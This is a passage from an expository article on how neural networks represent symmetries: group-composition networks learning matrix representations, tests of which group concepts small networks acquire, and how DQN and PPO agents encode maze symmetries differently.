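| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.40 |

The scores fall with depth for both kinds of change, although only the hue changes form a group. A deep layer with a low score may still hold the information, because a nonlinear operator might still describe the change's effect. Sun concludes that simple operators of a fixed form account for less of that effect with depth.

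### Networks trained on group operations

Group structure is easier to find in small networks trained on the operation of a group. Such a network receives two elements $x$ and $y$ and has to predict their composition $x \star y$. In clock arithmetic, for example, 9 and 5 give 2. If the elements are shuffles of five cards, the answer is the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

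Networks trained on clock arithmetic represent each number by sines and cosines, which place it at an angle on a circle. Angles aren't enough for card shuffles, because the order of two shuffles matters, unlike the order of two rotations in a plane. We can instead assign each shuffle a matrix so that the matrices compose as the shuffles do. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices an irreducible representation if we can't break it into smaller ones. We can call it a matrix copy of the group, because we use "representation" in a different sense.

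Researchers disagreed about how the networks use these matrices. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. Stander and colleagues later studied the same kind of network and described a process of elimination. In their account, each neuron is associated with a set of answers. The neuron is inactive when the correct answer is in that set, and otherwise raises the scores of the answers outside the set.

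In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts describe real properties of the weights, but neither explains the whole calculation. Chughtai and colleagues don't explain how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues' description fits many different sets of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues noticed that the weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For five cards, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and shuffling the cards shuffles the vectors in the same way. In their account, the score of a possible answer $z$ depends only on

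$$x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1},$$

which is the identity exactly when $z = x \star y$. If we change $x$ or $y$, the same scores move to different answers. The network is therefore approximately equivariant in each input, although nothing in its design required this.

Wu and colleagues checked the account by turning it into a proof that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. A more complete account should allow a shorter proof or a better guarantee. Their proof took 30% of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. For the other 55% of networks, the account may be incomplete or the method of proof too weak.

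*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can produce this kind of structure in two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. From almost any random starting weights, each neuron ends up using a single matrix copy of the group (together with its complex conjugate). When the order of composition doesn't matter, this is the copy that was dominant in the neuron at the start. The theorem assumes that the network trains on every pair of elements, so it doesn't explain how a network gets the right answer for pairs left out of training.

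### Which group concepts the networks learn

A network can compute a group's operation without learning the general concepts that mathematicians use to describe the group. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested small networks for three of these concepts.

The first was commutativity, the fact that $x \star y = y \star x$ in clock arithmetic. During training, the networks began to give the same answer to $x \star y$ and $y \star x$ sooner than to other pairs with equal answers. Their activations for the two orders were also more alike. For elements left out of training, the two answers agreed more often than chance, but not reliably. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

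The networks showed no sign of treating the identity element as special. Accuracy on questions that involve the identity rose at the same rate as accuracy on all questions, and no network could reliably predict that $g \star e = g$ for an element $g$ that it hadn't seen as an input. This last test was very hard to pass, however, because each element has its own input unit, and training never showed the networks which answer an unseen input unit corresponds to.

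Networks were as accurate within a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one, as they were overall. But linear probes could often detect whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup, and did so better than for random sets of the same size. Probe results varied from run to run, and for some accurate networks they were close to guessing. For shuffles of five objects, probes could detect the subgroup in networks that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn the task, but not in those that took 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that slower training may lead to cleaner solutions.

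### Agents that learn different symmetries

Reinforcement learning tasks also have symmetries, and what an agent learns about them depends on how we train it. Suppose a task has four rooms in a square, with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. Reflecting the square across the diagonal from start to goal swaps the top-left and bottom-right rooms, "up" and "right", and "down" and "left". The dynamics and rewards stay the same, so we can treat the two swapped rooms as one and solve a smaller task. The map from the original task to the smaller one is called an MDP homomorphism.

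The two corner rooms are equally close to the goal, but the best action is "right" in one and "up" in the other. This gives two natural ways to call states alike, either because they are mirror images of each other or because they share a best action.

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, June 2026) compares how two networks represent states in a maze based on an experiment with mice. The networks were identical except for their output layers. One was trained with DQN, which learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest value, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both solved the maze, but the DQN network had similar activations for states that are equivalent under the maze's symmetries, while the PPO network had similar activations for states with the same best action.

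In this maze, few pairs of states are symmetric and also share a best action. Symmetric pairs make up 2.4% of all pairs, and pairs that share a best action make up 30%. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are also symmetric, so the overlap can't explain PPO's result. However, 62% of symmetric pairs share a best action, which accounts for some of the similarity between same-action states in the DQN network.

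DQN and PPO also learn from different data, since DQN reuses old experience and PPO uses experience from its current policy. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third agent that learns values, like DQN, but from the experience of its current policy, like PPO. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the training objective causes the difference. They found the same pattern in a pole-balancing task and in the game Pong, although there they could test only mirror images, and the effect in Pong was weaker.

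The difference might affect how well agents adapt to new tasks. When Halvagal and colleagues moved agents from one Atari game to another, earlier training usually helped DQN but mostly either didn't help PPO or made it worse. DQN clearly failed only in the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the symmetry changes from vertical to horizontal. These results come from three games and three runs each, and Halvagal and colleagues describe them as a correlation.

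They also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, text descriptions of the maze. States with the same best action had similar activations under every description. Symmetric states stood out clearly only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, not when it listed the connections.

These results don't show that the symmetries act as a group on the representations. Halvagal and colleagues measured invariance, or whether symmetric states have similar activations, and left testing for equivariance to future work. Equivariance requires only a fixed matrix $W$ that maps each state's activations to those of its mirror image. A PPO network could represent mirror images far apart and still have such a matrix. Even the DQN network can't be fully invariant, because it would then choose the same action in both corner rooms. The results also depend on cosine similarity, which can change with the choice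 of coordinates.

### What is lost without a group action

If we know how a group acts on a representation, we can work out everything the group leaves unchanged without running experiments. Suppose turning the colour wheel by $\Delta$ leaves some of the numbers in a representation fixed, rotates one pair by $\Delta$, and rotates another pair by $2\Delta$. The orbit of each point is a closed loop, and a property is independent of hue exactly when it is constant on every loop. The basic invariants are therefore the fixed numbers, the length of each pair, and the angle of the second pair minus twice the angle of the first. Every other invariant is a function of these.

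This doesn't work for blurring, because the sets of states we can reach from different starting points overlap. With whole-number brightness, the pixel pairs (10, 0) and (0, 10) both become (5, 5) after ten blurs. Blurring can't turn either of them into the other, and it leaves (5, 5) unchanged. Yet any property that ten blurs leave unchanged must be the same for all three pairs. To find the invariants, we have to trace which starting points eventually reach the same state.

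If the encoder represents two states identically before a change but differently after it, we can't trace the change within the representation. We then have to choose one property at a time, such as a probe's reading of an object's shape, and compare it on real pictures before and after each change. A reading that stays the same when we rotate the hue of cups by 30 degrees could still change when we rotate the hue of chairs by 90. Halvagal and colleagues had to work this way, choosing two kinds of similarity in advance and testing each. If their networks had also learned a third kind, these tests wouldn't have revealed it.
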